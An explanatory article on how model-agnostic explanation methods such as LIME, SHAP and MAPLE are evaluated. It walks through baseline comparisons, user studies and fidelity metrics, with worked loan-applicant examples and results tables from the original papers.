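# How model-agnostic explanation methods are evaluated: baseline comparisons against LIME, and user interviews and surveys

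## What a model-agnostic explainer does and the two ways to evaluate one

A model-agnostic explainer explains a machine learning model's predictions using only the model's inputs and outputs. Such explainers are part of explainable artificial intelligence (XAI), the field that tries to make complex models understandable to the people who use them or are affected by their decisions. Researchers call a deep neural network or a large ensemble of decision trees a black box because it has so many parameters that even someone who can read them all cannot tell why it made a particular prediction. An explainer feeds inputs to the black box, records the outputs and summarizes the results in a readable form, usually a short list of features with a weight for each.

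Researchers have proposed dozens of explainers. To argue that a new one works, they usually show either that it scores better than an existing one, very often LIME, on some metric, or that people who see its output judge it favourably. How much either result proves depends on what an explainer computes, so this section describes that first.

Suppose a bank's model takes four inputs for each loan applicant: yearly income, debt as a share of income, years in the current job, and payments missed in the past two years. It estimates the probability that the applicant will repay, and the bank refuses anyone below 0.5. One applicant gets 0.27 and asks why.

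A local explanation covers the model's decision about that applicant. A global explanation describes how the model behaves over all applicants, for instance with a curve of the average prediction against income. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, use a rejected loan application as their example of the local case, and suggest that global explanations matter more for scientific understanding or for detecting bias. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, the paper that introduced LIME, point out that a feature that is important globally may not matter near a given input. For example, income may decide most of the bank's applications but play no part in this one.

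Explainers also differ in what they need from the model. A model-specific explainer uses the internals of one family of models. *Which LIME should I trust?* (Knab, Marton and colleagues, 2025), a survey of LIME variants, gives activation maps in neural networks as an example. A model-agnostic explainer only needs to query the model. The bank could replace its tree ensemble with a neural network and keep the same explainer, or run it on both models and compare the results. The drawback is that the explainer has to infer everything it reports from input-output pairs.

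### LIME in four steps

LIME stands for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations. A function too complicated to describe everywhere may be simple near one point, so LIME fits a simple model, called the surrogate, to the black box's behaviour around one input. The surrogate serves as the explanation. Knab and colleagues break the procedure into four steps.

The first is to make features that a person can read. For a text, each feature is the presence or absence of a word. For an image, the features are superpixels, which are contiguous patches of similar pixels. For a table, LIME's default code cuts each numerical column into four bins at the quartiles of the training data (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020, *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*). The applicant's record becomes a list of statements that are true of the applicant, such as "more than two missed payments", so LIME represents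 the applicant as a string of ones.

LIME then makes up other applicants. For each one, it picks one of the four bins in every column with equal probability and draws a value inside that bin from a truncated normal distribution. It records a 1 for every column in which the made-up applicant falls into the same bin as the real one, and a 0 otherwise. The black box then predicts an outcome for each made-up applicant. Because LIME draws the columns independently, the sample loses any link between income and debt in the real data, and some of the made-up applicants have combinations of values that a real applicant is unlikely to have.

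The third step fits the surrogate. Each sample z gets a weight that falls with its distance D from the explained input x:

πₓ(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²)

The constant σ is the kernel width, which fixes how fast the weight falls. LIME then looks for the linear function g with the smallest weighted squared loss,

L(f, g, πₓ) = Σ πₓ(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))²

where f is the black box, z′ is the string of ones and zeros that belongs to z, and the sum runs over all samples. A miss close to x costs more than the same miss far away. Ribeiro and colleagues add a penalty on the complexity of g, which in their linear version simply forbids more than K features. They choose the K features with the lasso, a form of regression that drives small weights to zero, and then refit the weights by least squares.

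With four columns, the package's default kernel width is 0.75 × √4 = 1.5, and for binned data D² is the number of columns in which a sample has left the applicant's bin. One changed column gives a weight of 0.64, two give 0.41, three 0.26 and four 0.17. Of the default 5,000 samples, about 20 can be expected to share all four bins with the applicant and about 1,600 to share none, so the samples are "local" only in a loose sense. *Explainability Fact Sheets* (Sokol and Flach, 2019) also notes that binning before sampling produces something closer to a global neighbourhood, and that the weights have to compensate. Published accounts of the kernel do not quite agree. Garreau and von Luxburg write the denominator as 2ν² and give the default width ν as √(0.75d) for d columns, so in their version a sample that shares no bin with the applicant still has a weight of 0.51.

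Last, LIME shows the coefficients. The applicant might see this list (the figures are invented): more than two missed payments, −0.22; debt above 45% of income, −0.15; income between 38,000 and 52,000, +0.04; under a year in the job, −0.03. With an intercept of 0.66, these add up to a surrogate prediction of 0.30, while the black box gave 0.27. The package returns the surrogate's prediction and the R² of the fit, so a user can see how large the gap is.

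The coefficient of −0.22 is easiest to interpret when the kernel is very wide and there are many samples. Under the formula that Garreau and von Luxburg derive, it is then the average black-box output over samples inside the applicant's bin minus the average over samples outside it. Made-up applicants with more than two missed payments would, on average, score 0.22 lower than the others. With a narrower kernel, the formula also includes the weights, and the coefficient is harder to interpret.

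A user can change almost every part of this. The documentation of the LIME package gives these settings for tabular data:

| Setting | What it controls | Default |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel width | How fast weights fall with distance | 0.75 × √(number of columns) |
| Number of samples | How many perturbed inputs the black box labels | 5,000 |
| Number of features | Maximum length of the explanation | 10 |
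| Discretiser | Where LIME cuts numerical columns | Quartiles |
| Sampling centre | Whether samples centre on the explained input or on the feature means | Feature means |
| Distance metric | The D in the kernel | Euclidean |
| Feature selection | How LIME picks the features it reports | Forward selection up to six features, largest weights above six |
| Surrogate | The simple model LIME fits | Ridge regression |
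| Random state | The seed for the sampling | No fixed seed |

The explanation can shift with these choices, and from run to run, which matters a good deal when LIME is the explainer to beat.

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, the best-known alternative. SHAP treats features as players in a cooperative game and uses Shapley values to divide among them the difference between the prediction and the model's average output. A feature's share is the change in expected output when its value becomes known, averaged over every order in which the features could become known. The shares and the average output add up to exactly the prediction, which is 0.27 for the bank's applicant. Kernel SHAP, the model-agnostic version, estimates the shares with a LIME-style regression that uses a different kernel.

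### Why nobody can simply check the answer

The bank can check its model's predictions against repayment records, but it has no record of the true reasons for the model's outputs to check an explanation against. If it did, it wouldn't need the explainer. Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, compare this to judging a clustering of unlabelled data, where the evaluator has only internal criteria.

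They also separate two possible meanings of "ground truth". It could mean the features that cause the outcome in the world, such as whatever makes people default on loans, or the features that influence the model's prediction. An explainer should identify the features that influence the prediction, so if a bank's model relies on a spurious correlation, the correct explanation includes that correlation. Human labels are therefore a poor substitute for the missing ground truth about the model. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026), a paper on heatmaps for image classifiers, notes that a model may rely on shortcuts far from human intuition and that nobody knows in advance which ones.

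Full access to the model would not remove the difficulty entirely. If the bank's known rule were to refuse anyone with high debt or missed payments, an applicant with both would still be refused if only one were removed. A method that scores each feature by the effect of removing it therefore gives both features zero. Shapley values, measured against an applicant with neither problem, give each feature half the credit. Both calculations are correct. Sarpong and Commey (2026) claim in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that no feature-attribution method is free of assumptions, since each one has to define things like what the absence of a feature means or which neighbourhood counts as local. When two explainers disagree, one of them may be wrong, or they may be measuring different things.

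Evaluators use proxies instead. A common one for surrogates is local fidelity, which is how closely the surrogate's outputs match the black box's near the explained input. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues object that a match in outputs does not guarantee a match in reasons, and the loan case shows why. If high debt and missed payments nearly always occur together among the test applicants, a surrogate that uses only debt will closely match a black box that uses only missed payments. Other proxies rest on other assumptions, and the thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) warns that conclusions drawn from them can vary across tasks and models.

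One can also test an explainer on models simple enough to explain by hand. Garreau and von Luxburg did this mathematically for tabular LIME. When the black box is linear, LIME's coefficients are proportional to the true ones, and features that the model ignores get a weight of zero, apart from sampling noise. For models that split the input space into boxes, as decision trees do, they found artefacts that could mislead a user. An explainer must work on simple models before it can be trusted on complex ones, and on this evidence LIME meets that requirement only in part.

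### A correct explanation can look wrong

These proxies are meant to measure faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation reflects what the black box does. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation looks to a person. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) stress that an explanation can have either property without the other and that conflating them is dangerous.

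A medical case that Garreau and von Luxburg retell shows how the two evaluations can disagree. In 2015, Caruana and colleagues described a model that predicted the risk of death from pneumonia and assigned a lower risk to patients who also had asthma, probably because asthmatic patients had been treated fastest and so more of them survived. A faithful explanation of this model would list asthma as a factor that lowers the risk. A doctor would rightly reject that as medically wrong, so an explainer tuned to please doctors would do better to leave asthma out. But including asthma would describe the model accurately and alert the hospital to a problem it needed to know about before using the model.

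Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell newsgroup posts about atheism from posts about Christianity. It reached 94% accuracy on held-out posts, but for one prediction LIME picked out the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. The training data make this explanation credible, because "Posting" occurred in 22% of the examples and 99% of those were in the atheism class. A reader who saw only the list of words could not have told whether the classifier or the explainer was bad. Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022), in *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, cite several earlier authors who describe this as a general problem with judging explanations by eye.

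The opposite failure is harder to notice. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a text generator that is trained on human-written explanations and attached to a separate model. Its sentences may read well, but nothing makes them match what the model did. In the loan case, such a generator might write that the applicant's debt was too high because banks often give that reason in their letters.

### Baseline comparisons, user evaluations and the three levels

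In *Why model why?*, Dieber and Kirrane (2020) reviewed the literature on model-agnostic explainers before testing LIME themselves. Their names for the two styles of evaluation are close to the usual ones. A "baseline evaluation" compares explainers using one or more indicators, while "user interview" covers both surveys and interviews.

A baseline comparison scores a new explainer and an existing one on the same metric. The bank's analysts might run LIME and a newer explainer on the same 500 refused applications, measure how far each surrogate's predictions are from the model's on similar applicants, and report the two averages. A user evaluation has people judge or use the explanations. The analysts might ask loan officers to rate the explanations, or to use them to predict the model's decision on the next applicant.

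Doshi-Velez and Kim offer an older, finer division into three levels. In application-grounded evaluation, the intended users do the real task or a shortened version of it. For example, loan officers would decide actual applications with and without the explanations, and the bank would count the mistakes. They say an important benchmark at this level is how well explanations written by humans help other humans do the same task. Human-grounded evaluation uses simpler tasks so that lay participants can take part. Participants might pick the better of two explanations, predict the model's output from an input and an explanation (forward simulation), or say what would have to change for the model to give a different output. Functionally-grounded evaluation uses a formal definition of quality, such as the number of features in the explanation, instead of human participants.

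The usual baseline comparisons belong at the functionally-grounded level. Doshi-Velez and Kim say this kind of evaluation is most appropriate once experiments with people have validated the formal proxy it uses. Beating LIME by giving shorter lists, for example, is useful evidence only if shorter lists serve people better and someone has tested that. This condition fits brevity better than faithfulness, because whether a surrogate matches a black box is a fact about two functions, which a survey of users can't settle.

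User evaluations fall into the other two levels. The survey *Interpretability and Explainability* (2020) cites the LIME paper's experiment with human subjects as a good example of the human-grounded level. Using experts does not by itself make a study application-grounded. Two loan officers who grade a set of explanations are the right people, but they have no task to succeed or fail at, and their grades are much weaker evidence than a drop in mistaken refusals would be. The two styles of evaluation can also overlap, because a user study can include LIME as a baseline among the explainers that participants see and score.

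Dieber and Kirrane describe the baseline evaluation as quantitative and the survey or interview as qualitative, but this holds only loosely because surveys can also produce numbers. If 200 customers rate explanations from 1 to 5, the result is a mean with a margin of error. Even when participants do little more than pick which of two explanations looks better, Doshi-Velez and Kim call the task a basic face-validity test "made quantitative". Nauta and colleagues make a more useful distinction within human experiments, where results can be numerical whether they are subjective (participants report the quality they perceive) or objective (the researcher measures how well participants perform).

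The two styles differ more reliably in whether the score comes from a formula or a person, and this affects which property the evaluation can measure. A formula can measure faithfulness, or a proxy for it, regardless of how the explanation looks. A person's rating mostly measures plausibility; the doctors in the pneumonia case would have marked down the faithful explanation. Forward simulation falls between the two, because people give the answers but the researcher scores them against the model's actual output. An explanation that persuades participants of the wrong reason should therefore lower their scores, at least on inputs where the wrong reason and the right one lead to different predictions.

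## How the original LIME paper tested its method

Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME in six experiments in the paper that introduced it. Three used simulated users, which are fixed rules that make decisions based on an explanation in place of a person. The other three used people. Every experiment scored something other than whether people liked an explanation, such as whether a participant picked the better of two classifiers. Sokol and Flach list all six as LIME's validation record in the LIME fact sheet that accompanies *Explainability Fact Sheets*.

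### Simulated users

The simulated experiments use reviews of books and DVDs, 2,000 of each, which a classifier has to label as positive or negative. Ribeiro and colleagues trained on 1,600 reviews from each set and tested on the other 400. They compared LIME with three other ways of explaining a prediction by a list of at most ten words:

- Parzen, a method that Baehrens and colleagues published in 2010, approximates the whole black box with a smooth function and reports the words with the steepest gradients at the explained review.
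- The greedy method removes the word that contributes most to the predicted class, then the next, until the prediction changes or ten words are gone. The removed words are the explanation.
- The random method picks ten words by chance.

To test faithfulness, Ribeiro and colleagues trained a sparse logistic regression and a decision tree to use no more than ten words for any one review, so they knew which words each model relied on. They measured recall, the share of the words used by the model that appear in the explanation. If the tree used eight words and LIME's list contains seven of them, recall is 87.5%. LIME averaged over 90% for both models on both sets of reviews. Parzen's recall was low overall, which the researchers attributed to the difficulty of approximating a classifier with so many input features. The greedy method did about as well as parzen on the logistic regression but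 much worse on the tree, because removing a single word from a review often leaves a tree's prediction unchanged. Similarly, removing one of the loan applicant's two sufficient grounds for refusal would not change the decision.

Of the six experiments, only this one scores explanations against the reasons a model is known to have used, so it is the most direct evidence that LIME is faithful. But it is a fairly easy test. A logistic regression is close in form to LIME's linear surrogate, and the explanations list ten words, the most that the models could use. Recall ignores the weights, so an explanation that named every relevant word but gave each one the wrong sign would score 100%. Adding irrelevant words doesn't lower the score either, as long as the relevant ones are included. Good recall on a small tree is also only weak evidence about a forest of 1,000 trees, for which nobody knows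 the correct explanations.

The next experiment simulates a user who must decide whether to trust a prediction. Ribeiro and colleagues labelled a random 25% of the features "untrustworthy", as if the user knew that they were artefacts of the data. If deleting those words from a review changes the black box's prediction, the correct decision is to mistrust it. The simulated user doesn't see whether the prediction changes and must rely on the explanation. With LIME or parzen, the user deletes the untrustworthy words from the explanation and mistrusts the prediction if the linear approximation's output changes. With the greedy or random method, the user mistrusts the prediction if the explanation contains any untrustworthy word.

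The score is F1 on the trustworthy predictions, which combines precision (how many of the trusted predictions deserved it) with recall (how many of the deserving ones the user trusted). These are the averages over 100 runs, in per cent:

| Reviews and black box | Random | Greedy | Parzen | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Books, logistic regression | 14.6 | 53.7 | 84.0 | 96.6 |
| Books, nearest neighbours | 14.8 | 47.4 | 87.6 | 94.5 |
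| Books, random forest | 14.7 | 45.0 | 94.3 | 96.2 |
| Books, support vector machine | 14.7 | 53.3 | 92.3 | 96.7 |
| DVDs, logistic regression | 14.2 | 52.4 | 87.0 | 96.6 |
| DVDs, nearest neighbours | 14.3 | 58.1 | 81.7 | 91.8 |
| DVDs, random forest | 14.5 | 46.6 | 94.2 | 96.1 |
| DVDs, support vector machine | 14.4 | 55.1 | 87.3 | 95.6 |

LIME has the best score in every row, and Ribeiro and colleagues report that all the results are significant at p = 0.01. But its large leads over the greedy and random methods are due in large part to the harsher rule applied to those two. When a quarter of all features are untrustworthy, ten words picked at random are all acceptable only about 6% of the time (0.75¹⁰), so the simulated user mistrusts nearly every prediction, whatever the black box did. The researchers chose this rule because the two methods give no weights, so the user can't work out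 how much an untrustworthy word mattered. That is a fair reason, but it means the table partly compares explanations that include weights with explanations that don't.

Parzen follows the same rule as LIME and is the better comparison. LIME's lead over it ranges from 12.6 points, on logistic regression for books, to 1.9 points on the random forests. The lead is therefore smallest where an explanation is most needed, since the forests have 1,000 trees and use averaged word embeddings (lists of numbers that represent word meanings), and Ribeiro and colleagues call them impossible to interpret.

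The task also suits LIME because the correct decisions are determined by deleting words from the review, and LIME fits its surrogate for text to the black box's outputs on copies of the review with words deleted. The experiment therefore largely measures whether the surrogate and the black box respond alike to deletions, which is close to local fidelity, although the researchers present it as a test of usefulness.

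In the last simulated experiment, the user chooses between two classifiers. Ribeiro and colleagues added ten artificial features to the reviews. In the training and validation data, each feature appeared in 10% of the examples of one class and 20% of the other, so a classifier could gain accuracy by using it. In the test data, it appeared in 10% of both classes and was useless. They then trained pairs of 30-tree random forests until they had a pair with validation accuracies within 0.1% of each other but test accuracies at least 5% apart, so the user could not identify the better classifier from validation accuracy.

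The simulated user reads explanations of B validation reviews, marks any artificial feature that appears in them, and then counts how many validation predictions would be untrustworthy given the marked features. The user picks the forest with fewer. Since B is small, it matters which reviews the user sees, and Ribeiro and colleagues proposed a procedure called submodular pick for choosing them. Write Wᵢⱼ for the absolute weight of word j in the explanation of review i. The importance of word j across all n reviews is

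Iⱼ = √(Σᵢ Wᵢⱼ)

and the coverage of a set of reviews is the sum of Iⱼ over every word that appears in at least one of their explanations. The procedure adds reviews one at a time, always taking the one that raises coverage most, which guarantees at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible coverage. A review whose explanation repeats words the user has already seen adds nothing. LIME with this procedure is SP-LIME, and LIME with randomly picked reviews is RP-LIME.

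Over 800 runs, the user chose the better forest more often with LIME than with the greedy method, whichever way the reviews were picked. SP-LIME did best, and its advantage over RP-LIME was large when the user saw only a few reviews. Parzen did only slightly better than chance, and the researchers left it off their chart. It had done much better in the trust experiment, where it came within two points of LIME on random forests. The two experiments used different kinds of forest, so the results don't contradict each other, but a ranking of explainers on one task evidently need not hold on another.

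The simulated user is also idealised, because it recognises every artificial feature and never misreads a weight. The human experiments examined whether real people could do anything similar.

### Human subjects

For the first of these, Ribeiro and colleagues reused the newsgroup posts about atheism and Christianity. They trained one support vector machine on the original posts and another on a cleaned version with many of the features that would not generalise removed. To see how the two would do in the real world, they collected 819 web pages on each subject. The original classifier scored higher than the cleaned one on held-out posts (94.0% against 88.6%) but lower on the web pages (57.3% against 69.0%), so anyone choosing by held-out accuracy would pick the one that generalised worse.

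The participants were Amazon Mechanical Turk workers, who do small paid tasks online. They knew the basics of religion but were not machine learning experts. Each saw both classifiers' explanations side by side for six documents, with up to six words per explanation, and said which classifier would do better in the real world. There were four conditions, with 100 participants in each. The explanations came from either LIME or the greedy method, and the documents were chosen by either submodular or random pick. With LIME and submodular pick (SP-LIME), 89% chose the better classifier, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. The standard error on the 89% is about three points.

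LIME beat the greedy method under both ways of picking documents, but participants did well in all four conditions, so the cruder method was often good enough for this task. No group saw the documents and predictions without explanations. Ribeiro and colleagues argue that raw data would not have been enough, citing a study by Groce and colleagues in which participants looked at many mistakes on the same newsgroup data without noticing its serious problems. That study offers some support, but it does not replace a control group.

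Most participants said they chose the classifier that used more meaningful words, so they were judging the plausibility of the classifier's reasons, not of the explainer's work. This can only succeed if the explanations are at least roughly faithful, since participants would have had to guess if the explainer had listed sensible words for both classifiers. The classifier with the more sensible words must also be the better one. That was true here, but in the pneumonia case a relationship that looks medically absurd was a real pattern in the data.

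The next experiment tested whether Mechanical Turk workers could repair the worse classifier, a harder task than choosing between classifiers. Each worker saw explanations of its predictions for ten documents, with ten words per explanation, and marked words that it should stop using. Ten people did this in the first round, and the researchers retrained the classifier separately for each of them without the marked words. Five new people then worked on each of the ten resulting classifiers, and five more on each of the next 50, which produced 250 classifiers after three rounds. The participants neither saw nor knew about the web pages that the researchers used to measure accuracy.

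Accuracy on the web pages rose more with SP-LIME than with RP-LIME. Ribeiro and colleagues show the gains as curves. A student seminar report, Grassal's *Interpreting Machine Learning Models via Local Linear Approximations* (2018), puts the average improvement at about 20% after three rounds, though this figure is best treated as approximate. A round took 3.6 minutes on average, so a chain of three took just under 11. Each chain removed about 200 words with SP-LIME and 157 with RP-LIME. Of those 200 words, 174 were selected by at least half of the users and 68 by all of them. When the first person in a chain chose badly, later participants tended to make up for it.

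This is the most convincing of the human experiments as a test of usefulness, because it measures the classifier's accuracy on data that nobody involved in the repair had seen. Explanations that merely looked good would not have raised that accuracy. But both conditions use LIME, so the experiment compares only two ways of picking documents. Greedy explanations, or even a plain list of the words most typical of each class, might have led people to delete much the same words.

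The last experiment used photographs of huskies and wolves. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad image classifier on photographs in which the wolves had snow behind them and the huskies did not. On 60 further images, the classifier predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, regardless of the animal's colour or pose. Twenty-seven graduate students, who had each taken at least one graduate course in machine learning, first saw ten predictions without explanations. Eight were correct, and the two mistakes were a wolf without snow and a husky with snow. The students said whether they trusted the classifier to work in the real world, why, and how they thought it told the animals apart. They then answered again after seeing the same ten images with LIME's explanations. Three independent evaluators read the answers and decided by majority whether each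 student had named snow or the background.

| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Named snow as a possible feature | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

*Explanation in Human-AI Systems*, a 2019 review of the explainable AI literature, lists this experiment as Ribeiro and colleagues' measure of trust. It lists participants' mental models, meaning their ideas of how the classifier works, as "not evaluated". That seems too strict, since the students had to say how they thought the classifier told the animals apart, and the evaluators marked their answers.

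At least 13 of the 27 participants named snow only after seeing the explanations. That shift is hard to dismiss even though the sample is small, as Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge. Some of it may come from a second look at the same ten images, because no group answered twice without explanations. The fall in trust is harder to interpret. Less trust was the right response to a bad classifier, but trust would also have fallen if explanations simply made people suspicious of any classifier. A second group shown a sound classifier could have helped distinguish these possibilities.

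### Chosen flaws, missing baselines and untested settings

LIME can display the flaws used in the human experiments. It can list a word from a message header or highlight a patch of snow. Ribeiro and colleagues also describe a case that LIME would miss, a model that classifies sepia-toned photographs as "retro". The tone belongs to the whole image, so an explanation based on which patches are present or absent cannot express it. The human experiments did not include a flaw like this, so they show that LIME can expose some bad classifiers but not how many it would miss.

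Five of the six experiments use text and the other uses images, so they do not test the binning and sampling that LIME uses for tables, which a bank would depend on. For the simulated experiments, the researchers also tuned LIME's settings by cross-validation and drew 15,000 samples, three times the package's default. The paper therefore provides very little evidence about how LIME performs when later authors run it on tables with default settings.

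The paper compared LIME with few baselines, even for 2016. SHAP did not exist yet, but Štrumbelj and Kononenko had published an explainer based on game theory in 2010. Ribeiro and colleagues discussed it as earlier work on perturbing inputs but left it out of their comparisons. The human experiments also left out Parzen, so the greedy method was the only rival explainer participants saw.

They did not test stability either. They call LIME "fairly robust to sampling noise" because of the distance weights, but report no experiment that reruns LIME on the same input and compares the explanations. In *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?*, Zhang, Song and colleagues (2019) concluded that fitting a LIME explanation involves sources of uncertainty that users should not overlook. Sokol and Flach warn in their fact sheet that explanations may be unstable unless the user fixes the random seed or samples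 deterministically. They also say that nobody had studied the consistency of LIME's explanations, which is a little too strong, since they cite the paper by Zhang and colleagues.

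## A baseline comparison step by step, with MAPLE and LIME

A baseline comparison usually has six steps:

1. Choose some datasets, often small public tables, and split each one into training and test data.
2. Train a black box on the training data.
3. Run the new explainer and the baseline on the same test inputs.
4. Score both with the same metric.
5. Repeat everything with fresh random splits and average the scores.
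6. Test whether the difference between the averages is larger than chance would produce.

The people who propose a new explainer normally make all of these choices themselves. Plumb, Molitor and Talwalkar (2018) followed this procedure when they introduced MAPLE, a rival to LIME. Their comparison is useful to follow because they explained their choice of metric and reported a setting in which MAPLE did badly.

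### How MAPLE builds an explanation

Like LIME, MAPLE explains a prediction by fitting a weighted linear model around the input x. But it fits that model to the real training inputs, labeled with the black box's outputs, instead of to generated inputs, and it learns from the data which training inputs count as close to x.

To do this, it trains a random forest, a collection of decision trees, to predict the black box's outputs. Each tree sorts the inputs into groups called leaves. A training input xᵢ gets weight from every tree in which it shares a leaf with x, and more weight if the leaf is small:

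w(xᵢ, x) = (1/K) Σₖ 1[xᵢ and x share a leaf in tree k] / (number of training inputs in that leaf)

where K is the number of trees. Suppose the bank's model treats all incomes above 60,000 alike. The trees then have little reason to split that range, so an applicant who earns 70,000 can have a neighbour who earns 150,000. Where the model's output changes steeply with income, the trees split finely and the neighbours are close together.

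This weighting comes from an earlier method called SILO. MAPLE combines it with another method, DStump, which ranks the features using the first split of each tree. MAPLE then keeps the d highest-ranked features, and the researchers choose d by accuracy on validation data. A weighted linear regression on those features gives the coefficients the user sees.

The neighbours can also reveal a jump in the output that the coefficients miss. In one simulation, Plumb, Molitor and Talwalkar drew 200 random inputs with five features and made the output a step function of the first feature alone. The local slope is zero on either side of a step, so a linear explanation would make the feature look unimportant. But the 20 most influential training inputs were off-centre around x when x was near the step, and they changed abruptly when x crossed it, so an analyst who plotted them could find the step.

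MAPLE can also make predictions itself by evaluating its local line at x. On eight datasets from a public collection at the University of California, Irvine, it roughly matched or outperformed ordinary tree ensembles in accuracy, except on one music dataset.

### A metric that a constant can satisfy, and its repair

The simplest way to score an explanation is to compare its output with the black box's at the explained input. Write pred for the black box and expₓ for the linear function that the explainer fits around x. The metric is then

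Eₓ[loss(expₓ(x), pred(x))]

where E is the average over test inputs and the loss is usually the squared difference. Lower is better.

An explainer can get a perfect score on this metric without explaining anything. Suppose expₓ is a constant function whose value is pred(x). For the refused loan applicant, this explanation would have an intercept of 0.27 and zero coefficients for income, debt, time in the job and missed payments. Its output at x matches the model's exactly, so the loss is zero for this applicant, and a constant chosen the same way gives zero loss for every other one. The LIME list for the same applicant predicted 0.30, so it would score worse. MAPLE has a similar unfair advantage when the black box is MAPLE itself, because its prediction is by construction the value of its local line at x.

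Plumb, Molitor and Talwalkar therefore proposed what they call the causal local explanation metric:

Eₓ,ₓ′[loss(expₓ(x′), pred(x′))], with x′ drawn near x

The explainer still produces its line for x, but the evaluator checks the line at another input x′, drawn from a normal distribution centred on x with standard deviation σ in every feature. A constant now has an error whenever the model's output differs between x and x′. The metric is causal only in the sense that it concerns how the model's output changes when someone changes the input.

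Plumb's follow-up paper with Perer and colleagues, *Regularizing Black-box Models for Improved Interpretability* (2019), calls the first metric point-fidelity and the second neighborhood-fidelity. Neighborhood-fidelity has become common. *A Learning Theoretic Perspective on Local Explainability* (2020) describes it as the usual measure of a local explanation's accuracy, and both *Probabilistic Linear Explanations* (2026) and *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) use versions of it.

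### MAPLE against LIME on eight datasets

For the main test, the researchers split each of the eight datasets into 50% training, 25% validation and 25% test data. They standardised every variable, including the outcome, to have mean zero and variance one. The black box was a support vector regression model, which fits a smooth curved function to the data, with the standard settings of the scikit-learn software package. They set σ to 0.1, drew five nearby inputs for each test input and averaged the results over 25 trials. These are the root mean square errors (RMSE), in standard deviations of the outcome:

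| Dataset | LIME | MAPLE | Change in error with MAPLE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autompgs | 0.282 | 0.150 | −47% |
| Housing | 0.366 | 0.206 | −44% |
| Happiness | 0.280 | 0.187 | −33% |
| Winequality-red | 0.295 | 0.204 | −31% |
| Day | 0.242 | 0.170 | −30% |
| Music | 0.326 | 0.304 | −7% |
| Communities | 0.338 | 0.323 | −4% |
| Crimes | 0.183 | 0.232 | +27% |

MAPLE had the lower error on every dataset except Crimes, where the difference was not statistically significant. If each dataset were a coin toss between the two explainers, one or the other would win at least seven of eight about 7% of the time. So the number of wins is suggestive at best, and the evidence is stronger on the datasets where the gap is wide. A significance test over repeated splits of one dataset can show that the result holds for that dataset and that type of black box, but not that it would hold for a new dataset.

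MAPLE's advantage is small or absent on the datasets with many features, which are in the bottom three rows. Communities and Crimes have about 100 features each and Music about 70, while none of the other datasets has more than 15. A likely reason is that MAPLE fits its line to real training inputs, and about 1,000 of those are sparse in 100 dimensions, whereas LIME can generate any number of inputs.

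The researchers also ran an easier test, in which both explainers explained MAPLE's own predictions. MAPLE's error was lower on all eight datasets, often by a wide margin (0.07 against 0.238 on Housing), though the errors were close on Music (0.181 against 0.189). This mostly shows that MAPLE produces good explanations along with its own predictions. For a bank that wants to explain a model it already has, the test on the support vector model is the relevant one.

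The support vector model was not always a sensible one to explain. On Crimes, its prediction error was 0.895, not much better than always guessing the mean, while linear regression had an error of 0.327 in the paper's accuracy experiment. Linear regression also predicted Day and Happiness almost perfectly, unlike the support vector model. This doesn't invalidate the scores, because an explainer should describe a bad model as faithfully as a good one. But anyone with those three datasets would have used linear regression and needed no explainer. The comparison also contains no deep network or large ensemble other than MAPLE itself.

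In the reviews NeurIPS published of the MAPLE paper, *Model Agnostic Supervised Local Explanations* (2018), one reviewer recommended only a marginal accept, mainly because the datasets were small. The largest had 2,214 rows. The same reviewer asked for SILO as a second baseline. Without it, a reader can't tell whether MAPLE's lower error comes from the learned neighbourhoods, which SILO already had, or from the added feature selection. The researchers replied that SILO's explanations would use many more features and so be more complex.

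That reply is fair, but it applies to MAPLE too. As a predictor, MAPLE with a random forest used an average of 54 features on the Communities dataset, and a list of 54 coefficients is hard to read. The causal metric ignores length, so an explainer can use more features to lower its error without penalty. Another reviewer doubted that the metric alone could convince anyone that users would find the explanations interpretable.

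### What the repaired metric measures when the neighbourhood is small

The change to the metric has less effect than it seems to, because it depends on σ. Suppose the black box is roughly linear close to x, with slopes v, and the explanation has slopes w. Let c be the gap between the explanation and the black box at x itself. The expected squared error at a nearby input is then

c² + σ²‖w − v‖²

where ‖w − v‖² is the sum of the squared errors in the slopes. The point metric would report c² alone. With σ = 0.1, the slope errors count for only a hundredth of their size. If an explanation gets one slope wrong by a whole unit, so that it misstates the effect of a one-standard-deviation change in that feature by a full standard deviation of the outcome, its squared error rises by 0.01. A gap of 0.1 at x costs just as much.

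The results in Plumb and colleagues' 2019 paper fit this calculation. They trained neural networks on some of the same datasets and scored LIME and MAPLE on both metrics, again with σ = 0.1. The figures below are mean squared errors over 20 trials for the normally trained networks:

| Dataset | LIME, at x | LIME, near x | MAPLE, at x | MAPLE, near x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autompgs | 0.040 | 0.041 | 0.016 | 0.018 |
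| Housing | 0.140 | 0.140 | 0.057 | 0.066 |
| Winequality-red | 0.033 | 0.033 | 0.013 | 0.013 |
| Music | 0.110 | 0.112 | 0.17 | 0.18 |
| Communities | 0.100 | 0.110 | 0.16 | 0.31 |

The two metrics give nearly the same number, except for MAPLE on Communities, where errors in about 100 slopes add up. So at this width the causal metric mostly measures the gap at x, which Plumb, Molitor and Talwalkar wanted to avoid.

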